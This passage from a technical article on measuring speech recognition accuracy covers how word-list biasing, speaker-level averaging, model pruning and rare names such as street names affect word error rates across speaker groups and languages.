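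The speech language models also did better on listed words near the start of the prompt, so Huber and Waibel sorted every list alphabetically to keep the comparison fair. They also tried filtering the list for each recording, asking Qwen3-Omni about each word separately and keeping only those it judged present. With 250 irrelevant words on the original list, the filter cut Qwen3-Omni's B-WER on the YouTube speech from 26.98% to 8.71%. Filtering takes a lot of compute, since the model has to make an extra pass over the audio for every word. After filtering, all three models still did worse than add-on B on the YouTube recordings.

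A method that works well on listed words can still make recognition of other words slightly worse. On earnings calls, add-on B with 250 irrelevant words cut the B-WER from 18.73% to 11.23% but raised the U-WER from 12.69% to 13.50%. The pooled WER fell only from 13.52% to 13.19%, which hides both the large gain on listed words and the small loss on all others. *A Neural Model for Contextual Biasing Score Learning and Filtering* (2025) also reports a slight rise in U-WER as the list grew, because the model sometimes favoured phrases that weren't in the audio. This happened even though the method discards more than 99% of a list of 1,000 or 2,000 phrases before using the rest.

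A real improvement on listed words can be too small to notice in pooled WER. In the cassette study, background information in the prompt lowered gpt-4o-transcribe's error rate on listed words from 23.7% to 22.0%. Those words made up 4.6% of the reference words, so that improvement alone would lower pooled WER by about 0.08 points. The error rate on the other words rose from 34.9% to 35.1%. For the smaller set of complete listed phrases, such as "White Pass", the error rate fell from 29.0% to 23.0%. Someone indexing the interviews by place name would notice that improvement, but it isn't visible in the pooled figures.

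Other changes help every group, so the pooled WER hides no losses. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* describes a model that writes a short analysis of the speaker's topic before it transcribes. Without a word list, it lowered the pooled WER on LibriSpeech's harder test set from 5.10% to 4.82%, the B-WER from 21.33% to 20.01% and the U-WER from 3.18% to 3.02%. Giving the ordinary model a list of 100 words instead lowered the B-WER further, to 18.47%, but raised the U-WER to 4.03% and the pooled WER to 5.56%.

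A team that adds biasing should also test the new version without a biasing list, since many users will never supply one. In *Peeking Into The Future For Contextual Biasing* (2025), the new model improved markedly on listed words when it had a list. Without one, it had a higher WER on LibriSpeech's harder test set than the model it was meant to replace.

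## Breaking the error rate down by speaker group

Testers can also break the error rate down by speaker group, such as people who share an accent or region. This is difficult because thousands of words may come from only a few dozen people, some of whom talk far more than others.

### Words, utterances or speakers

A tester can calculate a group's error rate with any of three denominators:

- Words: divide all the group's errors by all its reference words. This is the group WER used so far, and the only one of the three that adds back up to the pooled WER.
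- Utterances: calculate a WER for each utterance (one recorded sentence or request) and average over the utterances.
- Speakers: calculate a WER for each person and average over the people.

Take an invented group of four speakers, one of whom dictates long messages:

| Speaker | Utterances | Reference words | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 700 | 140 | 20% |
| Ben | 10 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
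| Carla | 10 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Dev | 10 | 100 | 5 | 5% |

The group has 155 errors in 1,000 words, a pooled WER of 15.5%. The average over speakers is 8.75%, and the average over utterances is 11% if each utterance has the same WER as its speaker overall. Three of the four speakers have a WER of 5%, but the fourth, Ana, supplied 70% of the words, so her rate largely determines the pooled WER.

Suppose a new version lowers Ana's WER to 15% and raises everyone else's to 7%. The rate by word falls to 12.6% and the rate by utterance to 10.2%, while the average over speakers rises to 9%. A team that looked only at the rate by word would think the new version was better for the group, although it is worse for three of the four speakers.

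The three rates sometimes agree. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that a ratio of two totals equals the average of the separate ratios if the denominators are all equal or the ratios are all equal. Rates by word and by speaker therefore match when every speaker contributes the same number of words, which is possible in a scripted test but unlikely in natural speech.

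Utterances also vary in length. If a speaker says only "yes" and the recogniser writes "yet", that utterance has a WER of 100% and counts as much as a forty-word sentence. Short utterances tend to be harder to recognise. In Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues' *Voice of India* (2026), a test of telephone conversations, Amazon's recogniser had a WER of 18.74% on utterances under two seconds and 10.45% on those over five seconds.

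### The case for averaging within speakers first

Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue that testers should always work out a rate for each speaker before a rate for the group:

group rate = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_K) / K

Here K is the number of speakers in the group, and R_1 is the average WER over the first speaker's utterances. A tester can instead divide each speaker's total errors by that speaker's total words, as in the table, so that one-word utterances don't count too heavily.

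They give two reasons. The first is the problem with Ana. A group's rate should describe the group, and a person who talks more isn't more representative of it. The second is that utterances from one person aren't independent. If a recogniser makes many errors on someone's accent, it will probably do so in all fifty of their recordings, so a tester learns much less about the group from those recordings than from fifty recordings of fifty people.

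Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues (2024), in *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset*, took the simpler approach of treating every utterance as a separate observation, which made the analysis easier to interpret. Their data suit this approach better than most. The 1,038 speakers read out music requests, about 193 each for most speakers and 96 for children, so no speaker dominates a group. They also scored each request as understood or not, instead of calculating a WER, so long requests count no more than short ones. With data like these, the choice of denominator hardly changes a group's average.

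Variation between speakers changes how certain the average looks. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, simulated two groups with the same true error rate, each with 100 speakers and 5,000 utterances. They then applied the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the utterances at random to estimate how much the result varies. A sound method would mistakenly find a difference between the groups in about 5% of simulations. When speakers varied widely in how hard they were to recognise, the bootstrap did so in 42.6%. A statistical model that allowed each speaker a different underlying error rate reduced this to 5.2%.

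The same thing happened with real speech. On LibriSpeech's cleaner test set, men's WER was 14% lower than women's, and on the harder set it was 34% higher. Both differences were significant in the bootstrap over utterances, although they point in opposite directions, but neither was significant when speakers were taken into account. The cleaner set has only 40 speakers and the harder set only 33.

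Averaging by speaker lets one person with an extreme rate pull up a small group's average. Herron and colleagues tested three recognisers on Fair-Speech, a set of voice commands from 593 people in the United States, and found speakers with an average WER above 100%. They left out anyone more than three standard deviations from the mean, arguing that such rates probably come from something peculiar to the person. Like dropping the words a recogniser misses, this is risky because it removes the people the system serves worst. A tester should first listen to those recordings to check for faulty audio, then report the group's rate with and without those speakers.

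Each group's error rate is worth calculating both over all its words and as an average of its speakers' rates. Readers can check the first against the pooled WER, and a large difference between the two group rates means that a few talkative people have a large effect on the first.

### An improved total and a worse result for 30% of the test

In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) looked for losses of this kind in compressed recognisers. In their system, Whisper's encoder, a stack of layers, turns audio into numerical features. A small network called a projector converts the features into input for a text model, Qwen2.5-3B, which generates the transcript.

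To make the system smaller, they removed the encoder's top layers, two at a time, up to eight. After each cut they retrained the projector from scratch on about 100 hours of read English and left the other parts unchanged. They did this for encoders with 12, 24 and 32 layers. They used no information about the speakers' backgrounds in training or in choosing the model. They then scored every version on 26,417 Fair-Speech utterances, separately for each of seven self-reported ethnic groups.

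Removing two layers from the largest encoder lowered the pooled WER from 21.6% to 21.1%. The last column of the table multiplies each group's share of the utterances by its change in WER:

| Group | Share of utterances | WER, all 32 layers | WER, 30 layers | Change (points) | Effect on pooled WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 29.5% | 27.2% | 28.1% | +0.9 | +0.27 |
| White | 21.3% | 20.6% | 20.1% | −0.5 | −0.11 |
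| Native American | 17.5% | 21.5% | 19.0% | −2.5 | −0.44 |
| Asian | 14.6% | 13.7% | 13.1% | −0.6 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic | 10.6% | 20.0% | 19.2% | −0.8 | −0.09 |
| Native Hawaiian | 3.7% | 13.4% | 13.7% | +0.3 | +0.01 |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 2.8% | 23.0% | 22.3% | −0.7 | −0.02 |

Before rounding, the effects add up to −0.46 points, close to the reported half-point improvement. Black speakers supplied the largest share of the test, and the increase in their error rate alone would have raised the pooled WER by about a quarter of a point. The gain for Native American speakers more than cancelled this increase. Without that gain, the pooled WER would have barely changed.

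The error rates should be weighted by each group's share of reference words, but the study gives utterances and minutes of audio instead. Minutes are the better substitute because Black speakers' utterances were slightly longer than average. Weighting by minutes gives pooled rates of 21.60% before the cut and 21.16% after it, which match the reported totals to within rounding.

Kolluri and colleagues resampled the utterances 2,000 times and counted how often each change reversed direction. The loss for Black speakers reversed in 0.9% of the samples, the Native American gain in 0.1% and the pooled gain in 3.8%. No other group's change was clearly different from zero. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because they resampled utterances rather than speakers, and Fair-Speech's 180 Black speakers recorded about 43 utterances each (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Towards measuring fairness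 in speech recognition*). Kolluri and colleagues also trained each version only once, and a second training run might have moved a group's rate by a few tenths of a point or more.

The system was also a weak recogniser to begin with. Veliche and colleagues ran the ordinary version of Whisper large-v2, which has the same encoder, on the same collection. Its WER was 9.52% for Black speakers and 3.7% for Asian speakers, about a third of the rates in the pruning study. The pruning study is good evidence that a pooled gain can hide a loss for nearly a third of the speech tested, but we can't reliably use it to estimate how much pruning would harm people who use a better recogniser.

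### Where the pooled figure showed the damage

In the smaller models, the same two-layer cut clearly raised the pooled WER, from 26.8% to 37.6% for the 12-layer encoder and from 20.4% to 22.7% for the 24-layer one. Every group got worse, so no gains offset the losses. Offsetting is most likely when a change does little harm overall, as when a 32-layer encoder loses two layers, because some groups can then improve while others get worse.

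The group error rates for the 24-layer encoder don't all match its pooled rates. Weighted by minutes, they average to the reported 20.4% with no layers removed and 27.7% with four removed, but with two removed they average to 23.3% instead of the reported 22.7%. Five of the seven group rates with two layers removed are, to within rounding, halfway between the rates with none and four removed. Measured rates would rarely do that, so these five may be estimates, though the paper doesn't label them as such. The rise in the pooled rate may still be sound, but the breakdown can't show which groups lost the most accuracy.

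Kolluri and colleagues also tested a second version of the largest model with LoRA, a set of small trainable adjustments to the text model. LoRA lowered the unpruned system's pooled WER from 21.6% to 17.7%. Removing two layers then raised it to 18.9%. Black speakers' rate rose from 24.4% to 26.4%, and every other group's rate rose too, so the pooled rate did not hide a loss here either. It hid one in one of the four set-ups.

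It didn't appear on Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. With the largest encoder, removing two layers raised the pooled WER on English from 12.1% to 13.0%, and the rate for speakers with Indian and South Asian accents rose from 15.8% to 17.8%. A team watching only the pooled WER would have seen a loss, but not that it was about twice as large for those speakers. In Dutch, the pooled WER rose from 11.8% to 13.3%, and Belgian speakers had somewhat higher error rates than speakers from the Netherlands at every depth. The Danish system got more than a third of the words wrong before pruning, and most of its groups were too small to compare.

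On Fair-Speech, the gap in error rate between men and women grew from 3.3 to 11.1 points as the largest encoder lost eight layers. This growth could reflect race rather than gender, because far more of the Black speakers' utterances come from men than from women, so a rise in errors for Black speakers also raises the rate for men. When Herron and colleagues compared speakers who matched on every recorded trait except one, the differences between men and women and between age groups were no longer significant, but Black speakers still had higher error rates. Kolluri and colleagues analysed each trait separately, so their results can't show whether the gap grew because of gender or race.

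### Points and ratios can move in opposite directions

People describe the difference between two groups either as a gap in percentage points or as a ratio of one rate to the other. When Kolluri and colleagues pruned the largest encoder further, the two measures disagreed:

| Layers removed | Pooled WER | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 | 1.99 |
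| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 16.3% | 18.0 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 32.0% | 42.8% | 22.2% | 20.6 | 1.93 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 | 1.92 |

After the first cut, the gap kept growing and the ratio fell. The gap grows whenever WER rises by more points for the worse-served group, but the ratio grows only if that group's WER also rises by a larger proportion. Black speakers began with about twice the WER of Asian speakers, so their WER would have had to rise by about twice as many points to keep the ratio steady. Over all eight layers, it rose by 23.8 points, 1.86 times the 12.8-point rise for Asian speakers, so the gap nearly doubled while the ratio fell from 1.99 to 1.92.

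Judging by the ratio alone, a reader might conclude that deep pruning had made the system slightly fairer, but by then it was getting about half of Black speakers' words wrong. The pooled WER is just as misleading. Kolluri and colleagues treated a pooled WER of 40% as the limit of usefulness. With six layers removed, the pooled WER was well below that limit, at 32.0%, but the rate for Black speakers was already 42.8%.

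The ratio and the gap between groups' error rates can both shrink when a system fails for everyone. With eight of the encoder's 12 layers removed, the WER was 103.6% for Black speakers and 91.9% for Asian speakers. The ratio had dropped from 2.03 to 1.13 and the gap from 18.4 to 11.7 points, but only because the transcripts had become unusable for both groups.

Improvements can produce the reverse pattern. Adding LoRA to the unpruned system lowered the WER by 2.8 points for Black speakers and 2.6 for Asian speakers. The gap between them narrowed slightly, from 13.5 to 13.3 points, but the ratio of their WERs rose from 1.99 to 2.20, because Asian speakers started with a lower WER and a similar drop was a larger proportion of it.

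The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of systems. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran nine recognisers on Fair-Speech and divided each one's highest ethnic-group WER by its lowest. The 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-ASR had the lowest WER for Black speakers, 8.45%, but its WER for White speakers was 2.79%, giving a ratio of 3.03. An older wav2vec 2.0 model had the best ratio, 1.58, but its WER for Black speakers was 41.6%, a result Ginjala and colleagues call "low-accuracy parity". Qwen3-ASR would be the better choice for Black speakers despite its higher ratio.

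The gap between the best- and worst-served groups can widen even when every group's error rate falls. In *INTERCORRECT*, Bravo-Bravo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned copies of a recogniser on recordings from 18 demographic groups, then merged the copies, adding corrections for people who belonged to two poorly served groups. Their best version cut the overall WER on Fair-Speech from 7.38% to 5.13%. It also lowered the average group error rate for age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic background and first language, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened for age and socioeconomic background. The averages don't show whether all the groups improved by different amounts or some group got worse. Determining that requires each group's error rate before and after the tuning and merging.

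### Averages over languages

When a test covers several languages, pooling all the words weights each language by how much of the test it makes up, while averaging the languages' WERs weights them equally. Bhogale and colleagues tested 14 systems on 536 hours of telephone conversations in 15 Indian languages, with a scoring method that accepts several valid spellings. The test has 51.7 hours of Telugu and 20.8 of Chhattisgarhi, so a pooled WER would count Telugu about two and a half times as heavily as Chhattisgarhi, regardless of how many of a product's users speak each language.

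Equal weights bring a different problem, which is that one disastrous language can decide the average. The test included two of OpenAI's transcription models:

| System | Hindi | Bengali | Malayalam | Gujarati | Average of 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9% | 44.9% | 97.0% | 98.2% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | 19.6% | 21.1% | 167.8% | 295.9% | 71.6% |

The larger model has the lower average WER, but the mini version had the lower WER in nine of the 15 languages. The mini version's Gujarati rate adds almost 20 points to its average, much as Ana's long messages raised her group's average. Without Gujarati, the mini version averages 55.6% and the larger model 62.6%. Bhogale and colleagues attribute such extreme rates to failed language detection and invented text. The average would mislead a company serving Hindi speakers and one serving Gujarati speakers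 in different ways.

Averages can also mislead when systems don't support the same languages. Saarika 2.5, from the Indian company Sarvam, averages 15.9% over the 12 languages it supports. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averages 16.4% over all 15, but also 15.9% on those 12. Saarika's apparent lead came from leaving out Assamese, Maithili and Urdu, two of which were among Gemini's harder languages.

Sarvam Audio had the lowest average error rate, 13.9%, but its rate ranged from 5.0% on Hindi to 24.8% on Maithili. Rates for whole languages hide differences too. Bhogale and colleagues averaged the WER of four systems that support every language and found that it ranged by district from about 4% in Nainital, in the north, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. Some of that range reflects which languages people speak in each district. Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu, far from the language's home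 region, had error rates of 55% to 65%.

Error rates for smaller areas are based on fewer speakers. The test has 349 Chhattisgarhi speakers from 67 districts, or about five per district, so one person whose speech is hard to recognise could change a district's Chhattisgarhi error rate by several points.

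## Testing rare words across speaker groups

Speaker groups can differ in WER for two reasons. One group may say more rare words, which recognisers tend to get wrong whoever says them. The recogniser may also make more errors on one group's speech even when both groups say the same words. A group's WER combines the two effects, which need different fixes. A list of expected names helps with unfamiliar vocabulary, while training recordings from people with a particular accent are needed to fix poor recognition of that accent.

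### Frequency bands by speaker group

To separate the two, a tester gives every reference word two labels, its frequency band and its speaker's group, and counts the errors in each combination. This invented test has 10,000 reference words from each of two groups:

| | A: words | A: errors | A: WER | B: words | B: errors | B: WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 9,500 | 380 | 4% | 8,800 | 440 | 5% |
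| Rare words | 500 | 125 | 25% | 1,200 | 420 | 35% |
| All words | 10,000 | 505 | 5.05% | 10,000 | 860 | 8.60% |

Group B's WER is 3.55 points higher. Its speakers say more than twice as many rare words, and the recogniser does worse on their speech in both bands. The table doesn't yet show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

One way to separate the effects of vocabulary and recognition is to calculate group A's WER using its own error rates but group B's mix of words. This gives 0.88 × 4 + 0.12 × 25, or 6.52%, so vocabulary adds 1.47 points and worse recognition adds the remaining 2.08. The tester could equally change the error rates first, using group A's words with group B's error rates. That gives 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 35, or 6.50%, so recognition adds 1.45 points and vocabulary adds 2.10. The answers differ because the error rate is 30 points higher on rare words than on common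 ones for group B, but only 21 points higher for group A.

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published the standard solution in 1955, for comparing rates such as death rates between populations with different make-ups. Her formula, which Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set beside a similar method from economics, uses the average of the two groups as the reference point. For word error rates, it becomes:

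vocabulary part = sum over bands of (average WER of the two groups) × (B's word share − A's word share)

recognition part = sum over bands of (average word share of the two groups) × (B's WER − A's WER)

| | Vocabulary part (points) | Recognition part (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | 4.5 × (−0.07) = −0.315 | 0.915 × 1 = 0.915 |
| Rare words | 30 × 0.07 = 2.100 | 0.085 × 10 = 0.850 |
| Total | 1.785 | 1.765 |

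About 1.79 points of the gap come from vocabulary and 1.77 from recognition, for a total of 3.55 before rounding. Common words account for more than half of the recognition part, even though the groups are only one point apart on them, because common words make up over nine-tenths of the test.

Kitagawa also gave a three-part version that keeps the overlap separate. Here it gives 1.47 points for vocabulary, 1.45 for recognition and 0.63 for the overlap, which arises because group B both says more rare words and has a larger penalty on each one. When the overlap is large, a tester should report all three parts, because a single split makes the answer look more exact than it is.

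A reader can do the calculation from a published table of word shares and WERs, without the recordings. The WERs may include insertions as long as each error belongs to exactly one band. The two parts can have opposite signs, so a group that says fewer rare words than another can have the same total WER even though the recogniser does worse on its speech in every band.

### How the bands change the answer

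The split between vocabulary and recognition is reliable only if the bands are narrow enough. Suppose a sixth of group A's rare words are very rare, against half of group B's, and the recogniser has the same WER for both groups: 20% on moderately rare words and 50% on very rare ones. The rare-word WERs are still 25% and 35%, as in the table. But the two-band table counts this difference in vocabulary as a difference in recognition. With three bands, vocabulary accounts for about 2.6 points of the gap and recognition for only 0.9.

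If the vocabulary part keeps growing when a tester repeats the calculation with more bands, the bands are too broad. But more bands leave fewer words in each cell of the table, and the rarest band for the smallest group may hold almost none.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, estimate rates for very small groups by fitting one regression to all the groups at once. The estimate for a small group therefore also uses data from groups that share some of its traits. In their tests, which included speech recognition data, these estimates were considerably more accurate than rates calculated separately for each group, especially for the small groups. The same method could give a more reliable estimate for a table cell with little data, but it moves the estimates for unusual groups towards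 those of the others. If the test has few rare words and group B has an unusually high error rate on them, the method may understate that rate.

In Kitagawa's split, a factor that strongly predicts errors may still explain little of the gap between two groups. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives the example of race and poverty. Race may strongly predict whether a person is poor, yet a change in a population's racial make-up may explain little of the change in its poverty rate between two years. Likewise, rarity may be the best predictor of an error in both groups and yet explain none of the gap between them, if both groups say rare words equally often.

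The split also doesn't identify causes. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease* applies it to deaths among women and men, and describes it as arithmetic that doesn't by itself identify a mechanism. In a speech test, the recognition part can include the effects of accent, dialect, cheap microphones, background noise and mistakes in the references. If group B's surnames have more accepted spellings, false errors such as "Mateo" for "Matteo" will make its recognition look worse than it is. The vocabulary part doesn't excuse the recogniser, because if people in group B mention more rare names because those are their relatives' names, they still get worse transcripts.

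### Comparing identical phrases

Another approach is to compare only recordings in which both groups say the same thing. In the best-known example, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They matched the recordings by age, gender and length, which left 2,141 from each group. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

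They then tested whether differences in what people said explained the gap. They estimated each system's vocabulary by listing every word in its transcripts, and these lists included 98% to 99% of the words each group spoke. That check is weaker than a frequency table, because a recogniser can have a word in its vocabulary and still get it wrong most of the time. But the Black speakers also used fewer distinct words, 5,651 against 6,280, and their sentences were on average slightly easier for three language models to predict, so these differences should, if anything, have made the gap smaller.

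Koenecke and colleagues also found 206 phrases of five to eight words that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. The error rates were:

| System | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

Averaged over the five systems, the word error rates are about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Both groups said the same words, so the gap must come from how people said them or how the interviewers recorded them. Koenecke and colleagues attributed it to pronunciation and rhythm, and thought the systems had probably been trained on too little audio from Black speakers.

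The matched phrases show little about rare words, though. Two people who happen to say the same five words in a row are usually saying something like "and then a lot of the", so the comparison mostly tests the common-word band. The systems did have trouble with rare words in the full interviews, where they regularly turned "Humboldt" into "humble" or "humbled". Removing every recording with a hard-to-spell city name barely changed the results, because there were so few such recordings. The pooled figure couldn't have shown whether the systems misrecognized these names more often for one group.

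Location also complicates the comparison, because the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, had error rates close to those of the white speakers and used the fewest features of African American Vernacular English. This supports dialect as the explanation, but the samples from each place were small.

In their pruning study, Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research that links some errors to grammar, such as the habitual "be" in "she be working", and to dialect more broadly. The five systems tested in 2020 are out of date, but when Ginjala and colleagues tested nine newer ones in 2026, Black speakers had the highest WER in all nine. The difference from White speakers was statistically significant for every system except Whisper-large-v3, where the rates were 10.25% for Black speakers and 9.42% for White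 speakers. In Herron and colleagues' data, non-native speakers often had lower error rates than native speakers because Black native speakers had the highest rates in all three recognisers tested.

### Whether Fair-Speech speakers said the same sentences

Ginjala and colleagues, Herron and colleagues, and Kolluri and colleagues all used Fair-Speech, but the first two describe its recordings differently. Ginjala and colleagues say the speakers all read the same sentences, and conclude from this that any difference in WER must come from the sound of the speech or from the model. Herron and colleagues say the speakers were not reading.

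The paper that introduced the collection supports Herron and colleagues. Veliche and colleagues gave participants broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song or make plans with friends, and participants answered with commands in their own words. The researchers avoided scripts because people pause differently when they read aloud and may mispronounce names they don't know.

Speakers in Fair-Speech could differ in vocabulary as well as accent. Requests for music, calls and messages are full of names, and people from different backgrounds may ask for different artists and have different contacts. Ginjala and colleagues measured real gaps, but their data can't rule out vocabulary as part of the cause.

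Herron and colleagues partly checked this by calculating the share of each speaker's words that weren't in a standard English dictionary. The share varied little between the larger groups, and the groups with the highest error rates didn't always have the highest share of these words. Vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, but the check is crude because it counts "gyroscope" as an ordinary word and doesn't distinguish famous surnames from obscure ones. Fair-Speech includes transcripts, so a tester can build the table of bands and groups from them.

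Having everyone read the same script removes vocabulary differences between groups. Herron and colleagues advise controlling the text when the aim is to measure only the effect of a speaker's voice. But if groups use different words in daily life, a scripted test will misestimate the error rates they experience. A company choosing a recogniser for its customers needs to know the everyday error rates, and an engineer deciding what to fix needs to know the effect of voice alone as well.

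### Controlling for the words in a statistical model

When speakers choose their own words, a regression can adjust for the differences. The model that Liu and colleagues used to allow for differences between speakers can do this as well. It is a mixed-effects Poisson model, which predicts a count, here the errors in each utterance, from the speaker's group, the individual speaker and other factors:

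log(expected errors) = log(reference words) + group effect + speaker effect + effect of other factors

The first term makes the model predict errors per word, so long utterances aren't penalised for their length. Exponentiating the difference between two group effects gives the ratio of the two groups' WERs with the other terms held fixed.

The last term can include anything the tester has recorded, such as age, noise or the text itself. Liu and colleagues simulated two groups that the recogniser treated identically. A nuisance factor that raised errors by 11% was present in 90% of one group's utterances and 10% of the other's. An ordinary comparison wrongly found a difference between the groups in 83.3% of the simulations, while a model that included the factor did so in 5.1%. Rare words could easily be such a factor.

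To control for the words spoken, researchers turned each reference sentence into a list of 300 numbers that roughly represents its meaning and added it to their statistical model. If a gap between groups remains, pronunciation or some other feature of the sound is probably responsible. On LibriSpeech's cleaner test set, men's WER was 0.88 times women's without this control and 1.01 times with it. On the harder set, the ratio went from 1.28 to 1.19. None of these ratios was clearly different from 1, so the example shows how the method works more than it establishes a difference between men and women.

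Each of the 300 numbers is an average over all the words in a sentence, so it is a poor measure of rare words. One surname in a ten-word command contributes a tenth of the average. A tester could add the share of rare words in each utterance as a separate factor. A second term, combining group and rare-word share, would show whether rare words hurt recognition more for one group than the other.

Veliche and colleagues applied the model to Fair-Speech, with speaker effects but no text, using a recogniser trained on social media videos. Its results sometimes disagreed with the plain WERs:

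| Comparison | Ratio of plain WERs | Ratio in the model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Men to women | 1.51 | 1.39 (1.26–1.53) |
| Black to Asian speakers | 1.16 | 1.81 (1.55–2.11) |
| Hispanic to Black speakers | 1.04 | 0.54 (0.47–0.62) |
| Middle to low income | 0.92 | 1.20 (1.08–1.33) |

Hispanic speakers had the highest plain WER of any ethnic group, at 5.09%, but in the model their error rate was about half that of Black speakers. This is probably because the model's group effect describes a typical speaker, so a few people with very high error rates affect it less than they affect plain WER.

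### Street names in San Francisco

In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of rare words across speaker groups. They asked 78 people in the United States to say "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco boulevard names, from "Washington" to "Junipero Serra", giving 2,262 recordings. They excluded two other people whose audio was poor and checked by ear that the remaining speakers had pronounced the names recognisably. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft transcribed the recordings. The researchers counted a transcript as correct if it contained the right name or a spelling that sounds the same, such as "Caesar Chavez".

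On average, the models got 44% of the names wrong. Accuracy was 64% for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for those with a different primary language. Of the 78 speakers, 19 named only English, 49 named English and another language, and 10 named only other languages. The overall average fits the two published figures only if the 46% is for those ten people, and accuracy for the 49 multilingual speakers would then be about 55%. The drop appeared in all four companies' models, but ten speakers are too few to estimate its size precisely. Zhou and colleagues found no significant effect of gender or age.

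Everyone said the same names, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the gap between groups. But the study gives no separate error rates for ordinary words, and a recogniser that handles someone's accent poorly may make more errors on everything they say. Without those rates, we can't tell whether the gap is wider for names than for other words.

The pooled WER understated the problem even in these very short recordings. Whisper-Large had a WER of 14% overall but got 27% of the street names wrong, though the second figure counts whole names rather than words. Street names make up 44 of the 102 words in the 29 phrases. They make up a far smaller share of normal speech, so the pooled WER would reflect even less of the problem there.

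#### What a list of the names achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the models lacked context. They told Whisper and Phi-4, the models that accept a prompt, that the user was about to give an address. Accuracy barely changed. The models were more likely to write a street name, but not the right one. When the prompt included all 29 names, average accuracy reached 76%.

The models were given a list of only 29 names that included the right one, whereas a real taxi service would have to list thousands of streets. They still got about a quarter of the names wrong, so part of the difficulty must lie in matching the sound to the name. A longer list of similar names would make that harder.

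Zhou and colleagues' first dataset used well-known boulevards. For a second, they drew 30 street names at random from each of 12 large US cities and recorded 97 speakers, none of whom had English as their only primary language. Whisper models averaged about 24% accuracy on the second dataset.

#### From a wrong name to a wrong place

To measure how transcription errors would affect drivers, Zhou and colleagues entered Whisper-Base's transcriptions of street names into Google Maps and measured the driving distance from the result to the intended street. Google Maps corrected some mistakes, such as "Alemony" for "Alemany". The average distance was 1.26 miles for English-only speakers and 2.4 miles for people whose primary language was not English, or roughly five and ten minutes of driving in the city.

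The calculation leaves out 212 transcripts (9% of the total) for which the service found no location, and six that were more than 20 miles away. Those are failures too, so the distances cover only the mistakes that a system would act on. Whisper-Base is also one of the weaker models, with accuracy a little over 50%.

Zhou and colleagues estimated that such errors could cause 43,500 hours of delay a year in San Francisco, assuming 2,000 spoken taxi requests per weekday and a five-minute delay for each. That would require every request to go through a recogniser as poor as Whisper-Base with nobody checking the address, so the estimate is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The distance between the intended and transcribed places is a better guide to harm than WER, which counts a name that is one letter off and the name of a place across town as the same error.

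#### Training on synthetic names

To fix this, they trained the recogniser on synthetic recordings of the names in many accents. The first attempt failed because the speech synthesiser, XTTS, gave cloned voices an American or British accent whenever it produced English. So they had it speak another language and put the street name in the sentence, as in "Estoy en Washington", which gave the name a Spanish pronunciation. They then cut the name out of the recording and checked it by ear. They did this in 16 languages.

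Retraining Whisper-Base on fewer than 1,000 of these clips raised its accuracy on the real recordings by 116% relative to its starting value for speakers whose primary languages did not include English, and by 60% for multilingual speakers. The abstract reports a gain of nearly 60% for non-English speakers, but that matches the figure for multilingual speakers. Accuracy also rose for speakers of languages outside the 16, such as Vietnamese. Training on a single language gave smaller gains and did not appear to help speakers of that language more than others.

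Most of the benefit seems to come from learning these particular names. When Zhou and colleagues trained the model on other street names and tested it on the San Francisco ones, overall accuracy rose only from about 40% to 46%, although the speakers with the worst transcripts gained more. A city service could still use the method, because it can download a full list of its streets. As with any change meant to help rare words, it should then measure accuracy on ordinary speech again.

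### African names

Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, tested 19 recognisers on African-accented English, including separate recordings of African names, spoken commands and numbers. These are the WERs for some of them:

| System | Names | Commands | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Transcribe | 60.07% | 27.60% | 20.21% |
| Microsoft Azure | 67.15% | 23.42% | 22.43% |
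| Whisper-large-v3 | 73.10% | 31.58% | 18.11% |
| Google Chirp 3 | 84.91% | 40.22% | 24.83% |
| Intron-Sahara V2 | 12.40% | 7.92% | 4.27% |

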